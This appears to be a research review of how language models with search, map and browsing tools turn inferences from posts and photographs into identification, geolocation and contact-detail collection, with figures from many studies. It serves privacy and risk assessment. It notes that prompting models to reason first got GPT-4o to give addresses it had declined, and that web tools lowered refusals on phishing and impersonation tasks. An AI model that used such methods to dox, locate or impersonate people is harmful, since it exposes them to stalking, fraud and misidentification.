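# How search, maps and browsing turn a model's inferences into real-world targeting

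## From an inference to a target: terms and measures

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer questions and continue passages. Many current models can also read photographs. From an ordinary forum comment or holiday picture, such a model can often work out things that nobody stated, such as the writer's city, age or line of work, or the street where the photographer stood. These are latent inferences, conclusions that a model draws from its input and training but that the input does not contain. On their own, they tend to be vague. Targeting means singling out a particular person or place for contact, pursuit or harm. It requires actionable information, which is specific enough to use without further research, such as a name, an address or a working phone number.

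Tools can close that gap. A tool is an outside service that a model calls while it works, such as web search, a map database or a page browser. An agent is a model that calls tools over several steps and chooses each step based on the result of the last. Developers and regulators have to choose a unit of analysis, which means deciding whether to test the model alone, the model with its tools, or the whole setting in which people use both. Testing the model alone may be enough if it can work out a name from a comment without tools, but will miss most of the risk if finding the name depends mostly on the search engine.

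### Inference without tools

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the usual baseline, measured how much language models could infer about people from their Reddit comments alone. Its opening example is a commuter who complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model tested, placed the writer in Melbourne because the hook turn is a traffic manoeuvre particularly associated with that city. The comment names no place, so deleting place names would not have protected its author.

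For the main experiment, the researchers sampled 520 public profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, all from forums where people were likely to reveal something personal. They read every profile themselves, over about 112 hours, and recorded what they could of eight attributes, rating how certain they were and how hard each inference had been. They kept the 1,066 labels of which they were at least "quite certain". They then gave the comments to nine models, without search or the names of the forums, and each model made three ranked guesses per attribute. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time (top-1 accuracy), and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time (top-3). Its first guesses were best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), good on location (86.2%), and weaker on occupation (71.6%) and income (62.5%).

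Unlike the models, the human labellers could see which forum a comment came from and could use a search engine for hard cases. GPT-4 came close to them anyway, and it did better on the fourth of the five difficulty levels (84.2%) than on the third (77.9%). Staab and colleagues explain that level-four cases often require a person to look something up, such as a local drink, but not to reason much. A large model's memory can stand in for some searches. This complicates any later ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure what it contributed, because removing search lowers a model's performance less when the model already remembers the answer.

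They also put the model's cost at a hundredth of a human labeller's, and its time at 1/240. The comparison is between one person reading profiles and one person running a script that handles many profiles at once, which seems fair for anyone who has collected profiles in bulk.

The 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 matched the conclusions of careful readers, which no Reddit user confirmed. A second labeller reviewed some of the profiles and agreed with the first on 222 of 246 attributes, and GPT-4 reached 92.7% on those 222. The 85.5% also covers only attributes that a human could label. Eight attributes for each of 520 people make 4,160 possible labels, but the dataset has only 1,066, about a quarter of the total or two per person, even though the researchers had picked the forums for being revealing.

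Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymizer that removes places, dates, organizations and numbers, and GPT-4 still inferred the location correctly about 55% of the time. People editing their own writing may not do much better. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short synthetic texts and asked which attributes a model could infer from each. The participants did little better than chance, and their rewrites blocked the inference in 28% of cases.

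GPT-4 is now several generations old, but newer models still infer some attributes less reliably than others. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), GPT-5.2 Thinking's inferences from conversations earned high scores 90% of the time for the languages a person used, but only two-thirds of the time for current residence and 45% for family composition. Knowing where someone lives, and with whom, is much more useful for targeting them than knowing which languages they speak.

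The larger change since 2023 is that some models can now name a text's author directly instead of inferring the author's attributes. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no tools and no list of candidate authors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or their authors' names, so the model could not have memorized the answers.

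### The five steps

Getting from a text or photograph to a target usually takes five steps, which differ in what they require from outside the model.

1. *Infer attributes.* The model reads the input and concludes that the writer lives in Melbourne, say, or teaches chemistry. It can do this alone.
2. *Propose candidates.* Someone or something has to supply a candidate pool, the set of people or places among which to look for the right one. A model can draw a pool from memory, but only of people and places that its training covered well.
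3. *Retrieve evidence.* A staff list, a street-level image or a public register has to come from somewhere. A tool can fetch it, or a user can paste it in.
4. *Check it.* The model compares the evidence with the original input and rejects candidates that do not fit. It can do the comparing itself, but it needs something to compare. A model that checks a guess only against the memory that produced it has learned nothing new.
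5. *Act.* Somebody writes to the person, turns up at the address or publishes the name. A model can draft the message alone. Sending it takes a tool or a human being.

Steps two to four together make up deanonymization when they start from a record or account without a name and end at a real person.

A model can often complete the second step from memory for some people, but almost never for others. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate how well it knew each ICML reviewer, given only the name, on a scale from 0 to 3. It identified the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it found the username behind 69% of comments by accounts with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year, and 2% of comments by accounts with no activity there. People who have published a great deal are already in the model's pool of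 candidates, but everyone else has to be added from an outside source.

Outside data can also come from a static document instead of a search engine. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers and told it to choose from that list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible accuracy was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. A risk assessment that switches off browsing but lets users paste in a list therefore removes less outside data than it seems to.

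### Counting what is left in bits

Bits of information measure how far a set of facts is from identifying one person. If *N* people fit everything known so far, log₂ *N* bits are still missing, because each yes-or-no answer that halves the group supplies one bit. A fact that shrinks the group from *N* to *M* supplies log₂(*N*/*M*) bits. With about 8.2 billion people alive, singling out one person takes about 33 bits.

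In an invented case, someone posts about work under a pseudonym. A model uses remarks about transport and weather to infer the person's city, which has a million inhabitants. It uses the jargon to infer their occupation, which 500 people in that city share. A tool then finds a public staff page where only one person fits the other details in the posts.

| What the searcher knows | People who fit | Bits still missing | Bits gained |
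|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 billion | 33 | – |
| City | 1 million | 20 | 13 |
| Occupation | 500 | 9 | 11 |
| Match on a staff page | 1 | 0 | 9 |

By this count, the model's latent inference supplied 24 of the 33 bits. That leaves a group of 500 people, which is too broad for someone who wants to write to the poster or wait outside their house. The last nine bits identify the individual. In this example they were never in the text, and the model could not have supplied them from memory unless its training data happened to cover the poster well. This is why the tool can be said to contribute most of the danger even though the model contributes most of the information.

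The table also assumes that every inference is correct. If the city guess has the 86.2% accuracy that GPT-4 showed on Reddit, the searcher is missing about 22 bits on average instead of 20, because the writer may live somewhere else. Each further guess makes an error more likely. If the occupation guess is right 71.6% of the time and the two kinds of error are independent (they may well not be), both guesses are right in only 62% of cases. In the other 38%, the search continues in the wrong city or the wrong profession, where a staff page may still list someone who fits.

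### Unique on paper, hard to find in practice

Long before language models, research on anonymized data had shown how few facts it takes to single out one person. In the best-known study, *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used 1990 census figures to estimate that 87% of the US population, 216 million of 248 million people, probably had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code (the American postcode), date of birth and sex. The share fell to 53% when she used town instead of ZIP code, and to 18% when she used county.

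The three facts single out most people because there are, on average, more combinations of them than people in the US. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts them together at 29.7 bits, while the US population lies between 2²⁸ and 2²⁹. Some people still share a combination, however. A calculation on Cook's blog spreads the roughly 25,000 residents of an average ZIP code at random over 56,940 combinations (365 birthdays, two sexes and a lifespan of 78 years). The chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is then about *e*^(−25,000/56,940), or 64%. Using the 2000 census, Golle found a similar figure of 63% in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, which is well below Sweeney's figure but still most of the population.

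Movements are even more revealing. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) studied fifteen months of phone-location records for 1.5 million people. Each record gave a person's position to the hour and as precisely as the carrier's antenna spacing allowed. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the data coarser did little to prevent this, because uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would lose only about a fifth of their uniqueness. A larger population does not help much either. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* extrapolates from a million people to 20 million and finds that four points would still single out at least 73%, and five points at least 90%.

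A record can be unique to one person without naming them. Sweeney called a combination such as ZIP code, birth date and sex a quasi-identifier. She kept the term explicit identifier for data, such as a name with an address, that let someone contact the person directly. To link the two, she needed a second source that contained both. For twenty dollars she bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. States were releasing hospital records with the same three facts but no names, so anyone with both files could match them. Researchers later used the same kind of linkage to put names to film ratings that Netflix had released without them. Staab and colleagues warned that attributes inferred from comments could also be linked to actual people through voter records.

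The difficulty of making such a match, then, is what protects most people. This is practical obscurity, in which finding someone is possible but takes too much effort. The phrase became part of American law in 1989, when the US Supreme Court ruled that journalists could not obtain a man's criminal-history file from the FBI, even though many of the entries in such files are public events recorded in some courthouse. The Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, contrasts a "diligent search" of courthouses, archives and police stations around the country with a computerized summary in one place. Compiling the records changes the privacy interest even if every item in them was already public. Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) make a similar argument about the internet in *The Case for Online Obscurity*. They think people online rely on obscurity perhaps more than on anything else to protect their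 privacy.

An agent with a browser can carry out diligent searches, which reduces the effort needed for the third and fourth steps. Practical obscurity consists of that effort, so the agent weakens it even though it creates no new public records and makes nobody more unique.

### Measuring success and error

Four measures recur in experiments on this subject. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of all cases that the system answers correctly. Abstention means declining to name a person or place. If a system answers in a fraction *a* of cases with precision *p*, its recall is *a* × *p*. If it must answer every time, its precision and recall are equal, and many papers report that number as accuracy.

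Precision and recall can differ widely. Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013) describes how Sweeney and her team tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a DNA study. Of 1,130 volunteers, 579 had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team named 241 of these, or 42%, and the project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as matches. Precision was therefore 97%, while recall was about 40% among the 579 and about 21% among all 1,130 volunteers. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's own lab, puts precision at 84% to 97%. Volunteers judging their own risk would want both measures, because the same result can be reported as "97% accurate" or "one volunteer in five", depending on the denominator.

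A searcher can trade one measure for the other by abstaining, which means discarding low-confidence answers. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 was right on 27% of the public texts, but it was right 87% of the time in the quarter of answers where it stated a confidence of 25% or more. Keeping only those answers would preserve about 22 of every 27 correct names and cut the wrong ones from about 73 per hundred texts to about three. A system with low average accuracy can therefore still be dangerous if its stated confidence separates its good guesses from its bad ones.

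A guess at where a photograph was taken can miss by a few metres or by hundreds of kilometres, so researchers report accuracy at a distance. Accuracy at 500 m is the share of images that a model places within 500 metres of the true spot. If five guesses miss by 80 m, 400 m, 3 km, 40 km and 900 km, accuracy is 40% at 500 m, 60% at 25 km and 80% at 750 km. A circle with a 25 km radius covers almost 2,000 square kilometres, enough for a whole city and its suburbs. A circle with a 500 m radius covers less than one square kilometre, and a person can search it on foot for a particular front door. Guesses from text also vary in precision, so Staab and colleagues created a separate "less precise" category for answers such as "Ohio" when the truth was Cleveland, Ohio.

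### Cost and the wrong person

How much harm a system can do depends on its precision, its specificity and the cost per target. If each attempt costs *c*, each correct identification costs *c* divided by recall, so at a recall of 22%, ten-cent attempts yield a correct name for about 45 cents. A fraudster who writes to thousands of people cares most about cost and can tolerate poor precision, because a message to the wrong person costs almost nothing, whereas a stalker has one target and will pay a good deal for one correct address. That address may already be cheap, since according to the law article *Brokering Safety*, data brokers let abusers find their victims for a few clicks and a few dollars, with no language model involved. Because such alternatives exist, some studies measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than with what they would otherwise use.

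Errors usually harm someone other than the intended target. A system that names 1,000 people with 90% precision gets about 100 of them wrong, and when a wrong answer is a real person's name, that person may receive the threat, visit or accusation meant for someone else. Confident errors are worse because people have less reason to check an answer that sounds sure. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with a stated confidence of at least 80%, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download. Over 10,000 texts, those rates come to about 30 and 510 confident misidentifications.

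Search does not reliably catch such errors, because a wrong candidate also has a real address, employer and photograph. People have long been mixed up in compiled files. The Supreme Court observed in 1989 that the FBI's criminal histories sometimes contained information about other people with similar names.

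## Locating a photograph with search and maps

A model that reads photographs can guess where one was taken by using much the same clues as a person would, such as road markings, roof shapes, plants and the language on a sign. Its guesses are often right to the nearest city or region but seldom to the street, and to get closer it usually has to look something up. Experiments since 2025 have found that search and maps put many more guesses within 500 metres of the true spot, but can lower the share that are in roughly the right part of the country.

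An early informal test gave some evidence for this. In April 2025 Sam Patterson, a highly ranked GeoGuessr player, played five rounds against OpenAI's o3 and narrowly lost. In GeoGuessr, an online game, players mark on a map where they think a street-level image was taken. o3 had searched the web in two of the rounds, so Patterson repeated those two without search, and o3 did about as well. Five rounds are too few to prove much, and GeoGuessr is a poor test of search because a guess 200 km from the true spot still earns most of the points, and o3 could get that close from memory.

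### The loop

Commercial products such as Raven, formerly GeoSpy, also locate photographs, but research papers describe the process in more detail. *GeoVista* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual steps. The model looks at the photograph, writes out its reasoning and chooses an action, such as zooming in on a sign or searching the web. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the whole conversation and either chooses another action or gives its answer.

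*SpotAgent* (Jia, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the loop works well. The photograph shows a crowd running onto a football pitch. Without tools, the model recognizes a pitch invasion but not the teams, and it puts the match in the wrong place. With tools, it picks out an amber-and-black striped kit as a clue, zooms in on it and searches the web, which leads it to a 2007 match between Wrexham and Boston United. It then infers that the ground must be the home team's and looks up the coordinates.

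In the terms of the five steps from inference to target, the loop covers proposing candidates, retrieving evidence and checking it, several times over. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LocationAgent*, write the updating rule as

*L*ₜ₊₁ = { *l* in *L*ₜ : *l* is consistent with *e*ₜ₊₁ }

where *L*ₜ is the candidate pool after *t* steps and *e*ₜ₊₁ is the newest piece of evidence. Under this rule the pool can only shrink. That makes the search fast when the evidence is right and unforgiving when it is wrong, because once a misleading result has removed the true place, no later lookup can bring it back. Suppose that each lookup keeps the true place in the pool 95% of the time and that the errors are independent. After four lookups, the true place is still there in only 81% of cases. Real agents can propose a new place at any point, so they are less rigid than the formula, but they do not always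 recover.

Many lookups only convert a place name the model has already inferred into coordinates. Benchmarks usually require a latitude and longitude, and a model can recognize a building without knowing its coordinates. Jia and colleagues ran their agent on Im2GPS3k, a standard set of about 3,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. In 59% of the runs, the agent used only a tool that turns place names into coordinates, which adds no information about what the photograph shows. Anyone who got the building's name from the model could find it on a map in seconds, so part of the benchmark gain from tools would make little difference to a person using the model by hand.

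### What maps add

The clearest comparison comes from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Map*. Most of the team work at AMAP, Alibaba's map company. They picked 5,000 places at random from 20 Chinese cities and took one street-view or storefront photograph of each, half for training and half for testing. They called a test image easy if at least two of three models (GPT-5, o3 and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL) could place it within 10 km, which gave 599 easy images and 1,901 hard ones.

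The researchers worked on a smaller version, Qwen3-VL-30B. They tested it alone, then with a place search, street maps, satellite images and a zoom tool, and then after training it to use these tools. The table shows the percentage of images each setup placed within a given distance of the true location.

| | Easy, 500 m | Easy, 25 km | Easy, 750 km | Hard, 500 m | Hard, 25 km | Hard, 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
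| Model alone | 4.0 | 72.0 | 83.3 | 0.2 | 14.2 | 52.8 |
| With map tools | 33.1 | 56.9 | 64.7 | 10.8 | 19.1 | 38.3 |
| With map tools and training | 41.5 | 79.4 | 89.7 | 12.3 | 31.6 | 67.2 |
| Same, choosing among four runs | 45.0 | 82.3 | 91.3 | 14.9 | 34.4 | 68.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Google's search and maps | 20.9 | 80.7 | 93.8 | 4.0 | 29.6 | 67.5 |

On the 599 easy images, map tools multiplied accuracy at 500 m by eight but lowered accuracy at 750 km by almost 19 percentage points. With the tools, the model placed about 174 more photographs within 500 m of the correct location and about 111 fewer within 750 km, so more of its answers were either very close or far off. Among answers that were right to within 750 km, the share also right to within 500 m rose from one in twenty without tools to half with them.

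On the hard images, the model alone placed about four of 1,901 photographs within 500 metres of the true location, and with tools it placed about 206. Tools still increased the share of these images placed within 25 km, and began to reduce accuracy only at the 200 km threshold. On the easy images, they already reduced accuracy at 10 km, from 68.6% to 53.7%. This fits the way Ji and colleagues sorted the images. The easy images are the ones on which models already guess well, and a lookup can worsen only an answer that was good to begin with.

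Training then restored the model's accuracy at larger distances and slightly increased its accuracy at short distances. It used reinforcement learning with graded rewards: an answer within 500 metres earned a full point, one within 25 km at least 0.4 and one within 750 km at least 0.1. These rewards favoured keeping a roughly correct answer over risking it on a single match. On the easy images, access to the tools raised accuracy within 500 m by 29 percentage points, and training added another 8. It is hard to say how much of the training gain came from better use of the tools, because there was no trained version without tools for comparison. More than half of the training photographs also came from the same source and the same 20 cities as the test, while the rest were Google Maps pictures from around the world.

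A more basic reason to be careful with the 33.1% is that each test photograph was centred on a place in AMAP's database, and the model searched that same database in China, so the answer was nearly always there to find. A photograph of a back garden or a stretch of country road has no matching entry. The test photographs were also recent. Ji and colleagues avoided older benchmarks partly because shops that have since closed can contradict the map and mislead the agent, which suggests that old photographs would benefit less from map search.

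The pattern also held on other people's images, including GeoBench, which Wang, Liu and colleagues had assembled from ordinary photographs, panoramas and satellite images in 66 countries, leaving out famous landmarks and pictures with no geographic clues. On GeoBench, map tools raised the share of images that Qwen3-VL-30B placed within 500 m from 12.2% to 49.8%, but lowered the share it placed within 750 km from 90.9% to 81.4%. The effect is therefore not specific to AMAP's data, though the finished system's advantage over Gemini 3 Pro may partly be. On the hard Chinese images, the system was right to within 500 m almost four times as often as Gemini with Google's tools, but on GeoBench it was right only about one and a half times as often (57.9% against 37.8%).

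Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of tool. Across all 2,500 test images, the untrained model alone placed 1.1% within 500 metres. Adding only a zoom raised this to 1.5%, only web search to 1.8%, and maps to 16.2%. A place database is built for finding one shop among thousands, a task for which a web page about a neighbourhood is little use. A risk assessment based only on whether a model has tools would miss this difference. For example, an assessor who tested the model with web search alone would have concluded that tools hardly matter.

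### How a lookup spoils a rough answer

Ji and colleagues blame the loss at long distances on noisy results, such as wrong matches from the place search. This makes sense because a rough guess usually rests on many weak clues, so a model that misreads the roofs can still get the right region from the plants and road markings. A lookup often rests on a single clue, such as a shop name that matches branches in dozens of cities. Li, Xiao and colleagues contrast a McDonald's sign, which shows only that an area is commercial, with the sign of a business known around Beijing, which can identify the city by itself.

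Besides bad matches, the longer process itself must account for some of the lost accuracy, since a model can fix on one detail, lose track of its first impression or fail to finish. In the comparison of single tools, the zoom alone lowered accuracy at 750 km from 60.1% to 53.6%, even though zooming brings in no outside information that could mislead the model.

Instructions can also make a model less accurate. Li, Xiao and colleagues tested their agent on 300 photographs from a Chinese puzzle site, all of which people had located. The underlying model, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Vision, named the right city 58.0% of the time without tools, but only 49.7% with text search as its only tool. The researchers had told the agent to base every answer on something it had retrieved and not to guess. It tended to search for vague descriptions, such as cities with very tall skyscrapers, and the rule then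 kept it from falling back on what it already knew.

Even there, text search raised accuracy at 1 km from 2.0% to 21.3% and at 200 km from 64.3% to 99.0%, and lowered it only at the scale in between. When the agent could also search with the image itself, it named the right city 84.7% of the time and came within 1 km in 54.3% of cases. That result may overstate how well image search works, because the photographs came from the internet and a search may find the page where one appeared. Jia and colleagues renamed their test files to prevent a similar shortcut, since the original names contained Flickr user IDs that could have led a search engine to the photographer's page.

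Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSE*, looked at individual mistakes and found that agents go wrong in choosing what part of the picture to look up, what to ask and which results to believe. One photograph showed a large sculpture in Zuccotti Park in New York. An image search returned results that clearly named the park, but the untrained model rejected them because it judged that the buildings looked like Chicago. It then searched again with a smaller part of the picture and followed a false match to Chicago.

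When a model searches for its own guess, the results can add confidence without adding much evidence. One of Jia and colleagues' successful examples shows a theme-park parade with large animal floats. The agent suspected a Disney park, searched for animal floats at the Disneyland Resort in California, found pages about parades there and took them as confirmation. It was right, but Disney runs parades in several countries, and the same search would have returned the same pages if the photo had been taken in Paris.

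Other errors come from the photograph itself. SpotAgent placed a picture of Zurich Airport at London Heathrow because a British Airways aircraft was in the foreground, and then wrongly matched the surrounding roads and water to Heathrow too. A detail like this would mislead a model with or without a search engine.

The SpotAgent ablation also shows that one tool can correct errors introduced by another. With only a zoom tool, the agent placed 11.5% of the Im2GPS3k photographs within 1 km and 71.1% within 750 km. Adding a tool that turns place names into coordinates raised the share within 1 km to 13.7% but lowered the share within 750 km to 67.0%, presumably because a wrong name now led to a precise wrong point. Adding web search as well, which let the agent check a name before committing to it, raised the shares to 14.1% and 73.4%.

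### When there is nothing to look up

Whether search helps depends on both the photograph and the model. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests six models, with search on and off, on a benchmark called EarthWhere, which has two kinds of task. In the first, a model is given a panorama and chooses which of four countries, usually neighbours, it shows. The researchers removed panoramas with national flags or distinctive shop lettering. In the second, the model must find the street or exact spot shown in one of 310 frames from online videos in which someone explains step by step how to locate the scene.

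On the country task, search lowered accuracy by 1.7% on average and by 13.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The best result, 68.4%, came from Gemini 2.5 Pro without web access. Qian and colleagues had removed the lettering from the photographs, which left little that a model could type into a search engine. In one example, GPT-4o identified the country from the trees and the style of a fence, but with search on it got the country wrong because it overlooked both.

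At street level, search helped more often. On frames from YouTube, mostly of Europe and America, all six models became more accurate at 1 km. GPT-5 went from 50.5% to 63.5%, and the smaller o4-mini nearly doubled, from 27.1% to 52.7%. o3 gained only half a point, or about one photograph, and its accuracy at 200 km fell from 84.2% to 74.0%. Four of the six models became less accurate at 200 km, so the pattern from the map experiments also appears in larger commercial models that nobody had trained for this task. The sample is small (fewer than a hundred photographs), and the videos that reveal the answers are public, so a model with search might sometimes have found an explanation of the scene it was shown.

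Models did worse on frames from the Chinese site Bilibili, which mostly show China. Even with search, no model placed more than 6.4% of them within 1 km. Search does not make up for a weak first guess in a region that a model has little information about, because the model still has to recognize which clue is worth looking up.

Legible text is probably the most useful clue to where a photograph was taken. Jia and colleagues tested their agent on street scenes with shop signs and found that tools improved its accuracy at every distance, from 9.2% to 19.7% within 1 km and from 52.5% to 60.0% within 750 km. A readable shop front in the background therefore matters more to someone who posts pictures if the viewer's model can search.

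### What training adds without tools

Ji and colleagues had no trained model without tools, so their results leave open how far ordinary training could have gone. *REVERSE* tests this with a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on the Flickr photographs of Im2GPS3k. Li, Jia and colleagues first trained it without tools on four million photographs with known locations, then taught it to zoom, to search with part of the image and to search by text. The last column shows how often the model produced a usable location; the researchers counted everything else as wrong.

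| | 1 km | 25 km | 750 km | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 8.5% | 32.3% | 62.6% | 71.3% |
| Untrained, with tools | 11.2% | 36.0% | 60.9% | 83.0% |
| Trained on locations, no tools | 18.1% | 42.5% | 74.8% | 100% |
| Then trained to use tools | 22.5% | 48.3% | 73.5% | 99.1% |

Training without tools gave the largest improvement, adding 9.6 points at 1 km, partly by teaching the model to finish its answers. Tools and the training to use them added another 4.4 points. For the Chinese storefronts, by contrast, maps produced most of the improvement. A model can learn the places in many holiday photographs because thousands of other people have photographed them, but it cannot learn the position of every shop in a city, and that knowledge would soon be out of date anyway.

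Li, Jia and colleagues conclude that giving tools to an untrained model hurts its accuracy. But in their own figures, accuracy fell only at 750 km and rose at the other four distances they measured. Precision, which counts only usable answers, did fall, from 88% to 73% at 750 km and from 45% to 43% at 25 km. With tools, the model answered more often, but a larger share of its answers were wrong. Some of the extra answers may have been on harder photographs, so the tools may not have made any single answer worse.

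One part of the training addressed misleading search results. After each search, the model marked which results it considered useful and earned a reward for marking them correctly. Marking every result as useful earned nothing. Without this reward, accuracy at 25 km was 1.8 points lower. A model can evidently learn to distrust search results, though the gain is modest.

Models do not automatically use the tools they have. When Wang, Liu and colleagues tried to train GeoVista by reward alone, the model gave short answers and tended not to search, so they trained it on about 2,000 worked examples first. If an assessor gives a model tools and sees little change, the reason may be that the model rarely uses them rather than that the tools can't help.

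Apart from retrained versions, the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and their percentages do not carry over to the models of late 2026. Newer models can recall more without searching, as the author-naming results for Claude Fable 5.2 show for text, so search should help less with well-known places. They may also be better at evaluating search results, which should reduce the damage at long distances. They would still need search to locate a newly opened shop.

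### DoxBench: selfies, homes and a legal radius

Most location benchmarks use street scenes, landmarks or holiday pictures. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) wanted photographs closer to what people post of themselves, so they took 500 with iPhones in and around six Californian cities. They staged more than a hundred scenes with team members as subjects. Because the pictures were new, they could not have been in any model's training data or found by searching online. The dataset is called DoxBench, after doxing, the publication of someone's private details.

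Luo and colleagues sorted the photographs into three privacy levels. Level 1 shows an identifiable person in a public place. Level 2 shows a home or the area right next to it, with no identifiable person. Level 3 shows an identifiable person at a home or right next to it. A separate group of 46 pictures reveals the location mainly through reflections, for instance in a car door. They modelled this group on the case of a Japanese singer whose stalker worked out where she lived from a reflection in her eyes.

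An answer counted as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the true spot. California's privacy law uses that radius to define precise geolocation, which it treats as sensitive personal information. For comparison, 268 people without geolocation experience, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, also tried the task.

The people placed 6.0% of the photographs within the legal radius. With one guess per photograph, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 19.7%, GPT-5 17.4% and o3 14.7%. With three guesses, GPT-5 reached 22.0%. Weaker models, such as Llama 4 Scout at 3.5%, did worse than the people. Fewer guesses fell in the correct census block, which is roughly street level. The first guess from o3 did so for only 34 photographs.

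Most of the models often gave no address, which lowered their scores in a way the percentages don't show. GPT-4o answered for only 13% of the photographs, so its score of 6.0% looks the same as the human one. But nearly half of the addresses it did give were within the radius, compared with 6% of the human answers. GPT-4o is therefore about as harmless as an untrained person unless users can persuade it to answer, in which case it is far more dangerous. When Luo and colleagues simply had it reason through the visual clues first, it gave an address for about three-quarters of the photographs it had previously declined, and its address was within the radius for 11.6% of those it had declined.

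Luo and colleagues also combine answer rate and distance into a single score in bits. If a model answers in a fraction *v* of cases, its score is

*H*(*v*) + *v* × log₂(*A* / π*d*₁*d*₂)

where *A* is the land area of the Earth, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the median and mean errors, and *H*(*v*) is the uncertainty about whether the model will answer. (The paper multiplies the result by 100.) The people scored 13.1 bits and GPT-5 16.3. In plainer terms, the typical search area, π*d*₁*d*₂, was about 16,000 square kilometres for the people and about 150 for GPT-5. The *H*(*v*) term is odd, since it gives GPT-5 three-quarters of a bit for declining about a fifth of the time, and a refusal usually reveals little about where a photograph comes from. The models' distances also leave out outliers, which makes them look somewhat better than they were.

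Photographs of homes were harder to locate than photographs of people in public. On average, the share located within the radius fell by about 11 percentage points from level 1 to level 2 and by another 3 at level 3. For the reflection pictures, it was only 3.5%. This is mildly reassuring, since a home address is what a stalker would find most useful. Ordinary pictures of homes may be even harder to locate, because Luo and colleagues deliberately composed scenes with house numbers, licence plates and other clues.

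DoxBench's headline figures show what models can infer on their own, although the paper describes attackers whose models can zoom and search the internet. Luo and colleagues state that o3 ran without tools in the main comparison, and the settings they list for the other models include no tools. The best of the models still beat untrained people who were allowed to search the internet by about three to one. This human baseline doesn't show what a determined stalker could do with a week to spend on one picture.

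Two smaller experiments in the same paper do involve tools. In one, the researchers took photographs that o3 had misplaced by more than 30 km or given no usable address for, and tried them again in the web version of o3, which could zoom and search. The average error fell from 169 km to 43 km, and the number of photographs placed in the right neighbourhood rose from one to nine. But a second attempt at photographs chosen because o3 had failed on them will usually look better even if nothing has changed. The researchers didn't also retry them without tools, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from searching.

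The other experiment is a fairer test. It ran o3 with and without internet search on the same 50 street-level images from across the United States, each showing a private setting and a person with a blurred face. o3 placed eight images (16%) within the legal radius without search and seventeen (34%) with it, and the median error fell from 6.4 km to 1.1 km. With only 50 images, the true gap could be much smaller or larger. If the results are taken at face value, an assessor who tested o3 only without search would have found a real risk but underestimated it by about half.

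## Collecting contact details at three levels of web access

Most of the photograph experiments compared a model with tools to the same model without them. *When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) divided web access further, because finding a page and reading it are different abilities. It tested the same models with no tools, with search alone, and with search plus navigation, which let a model open the pages it found and follow links on them. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, in the versions available in July 2024. The scores are now out of date, but the design is still worth copying because it separates the effect of search from the effect of navigation.

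The models had three tasks: collecting contact details of computer science professors and students, writing social media posts in a professor's name, and writing phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link. Each task started from a known university, name or email address, so none required identifying an anonymous person. Gemini completed only the posts, so the table leaves it out. The models generally refused less often when they had web tools.

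| | GPT-4o, no tools | GPT-4o, search | GPT-4o, navigation | Claude, no tools | Claude, search | Claude, navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student names, precision | 0.2% | 6.0% | 99.0% | 1.2% | 5.4% | 90.1% |
| Student names, recall | 0.7% | 27.4% | 99.0% | 1.8% | 49.1% | 93.5% |
| Posts that passed as genuine, mild claim | 75.5% | 89.8% | 93.9% | 65.3% | 71.4% | 85.7% |
| Posts that passed as genuine, doubtful claim | 40.8% | 61.2% | 73.5% | 6.1% | 40.8% | 69.4% |
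| People who said they would click | 10.0% | 20.0% | – | 21.7% | 26.7% | – |

### Professors and students

For the professors, the researchers gave the models only the names of ten leading universities. The models had to list each university's computer science professors, then find each one's email address, phone number, office and personal web page. With navigation, GPT-4o named 570 professors. It found the email address of 95.9% of them, the office of 91.2%, the web page of 77.7% and the phone number of 71.4%. Claude named 612 and found a higher share of their web pages (92.0%) but a lower share of their phone numbers (62.4%).

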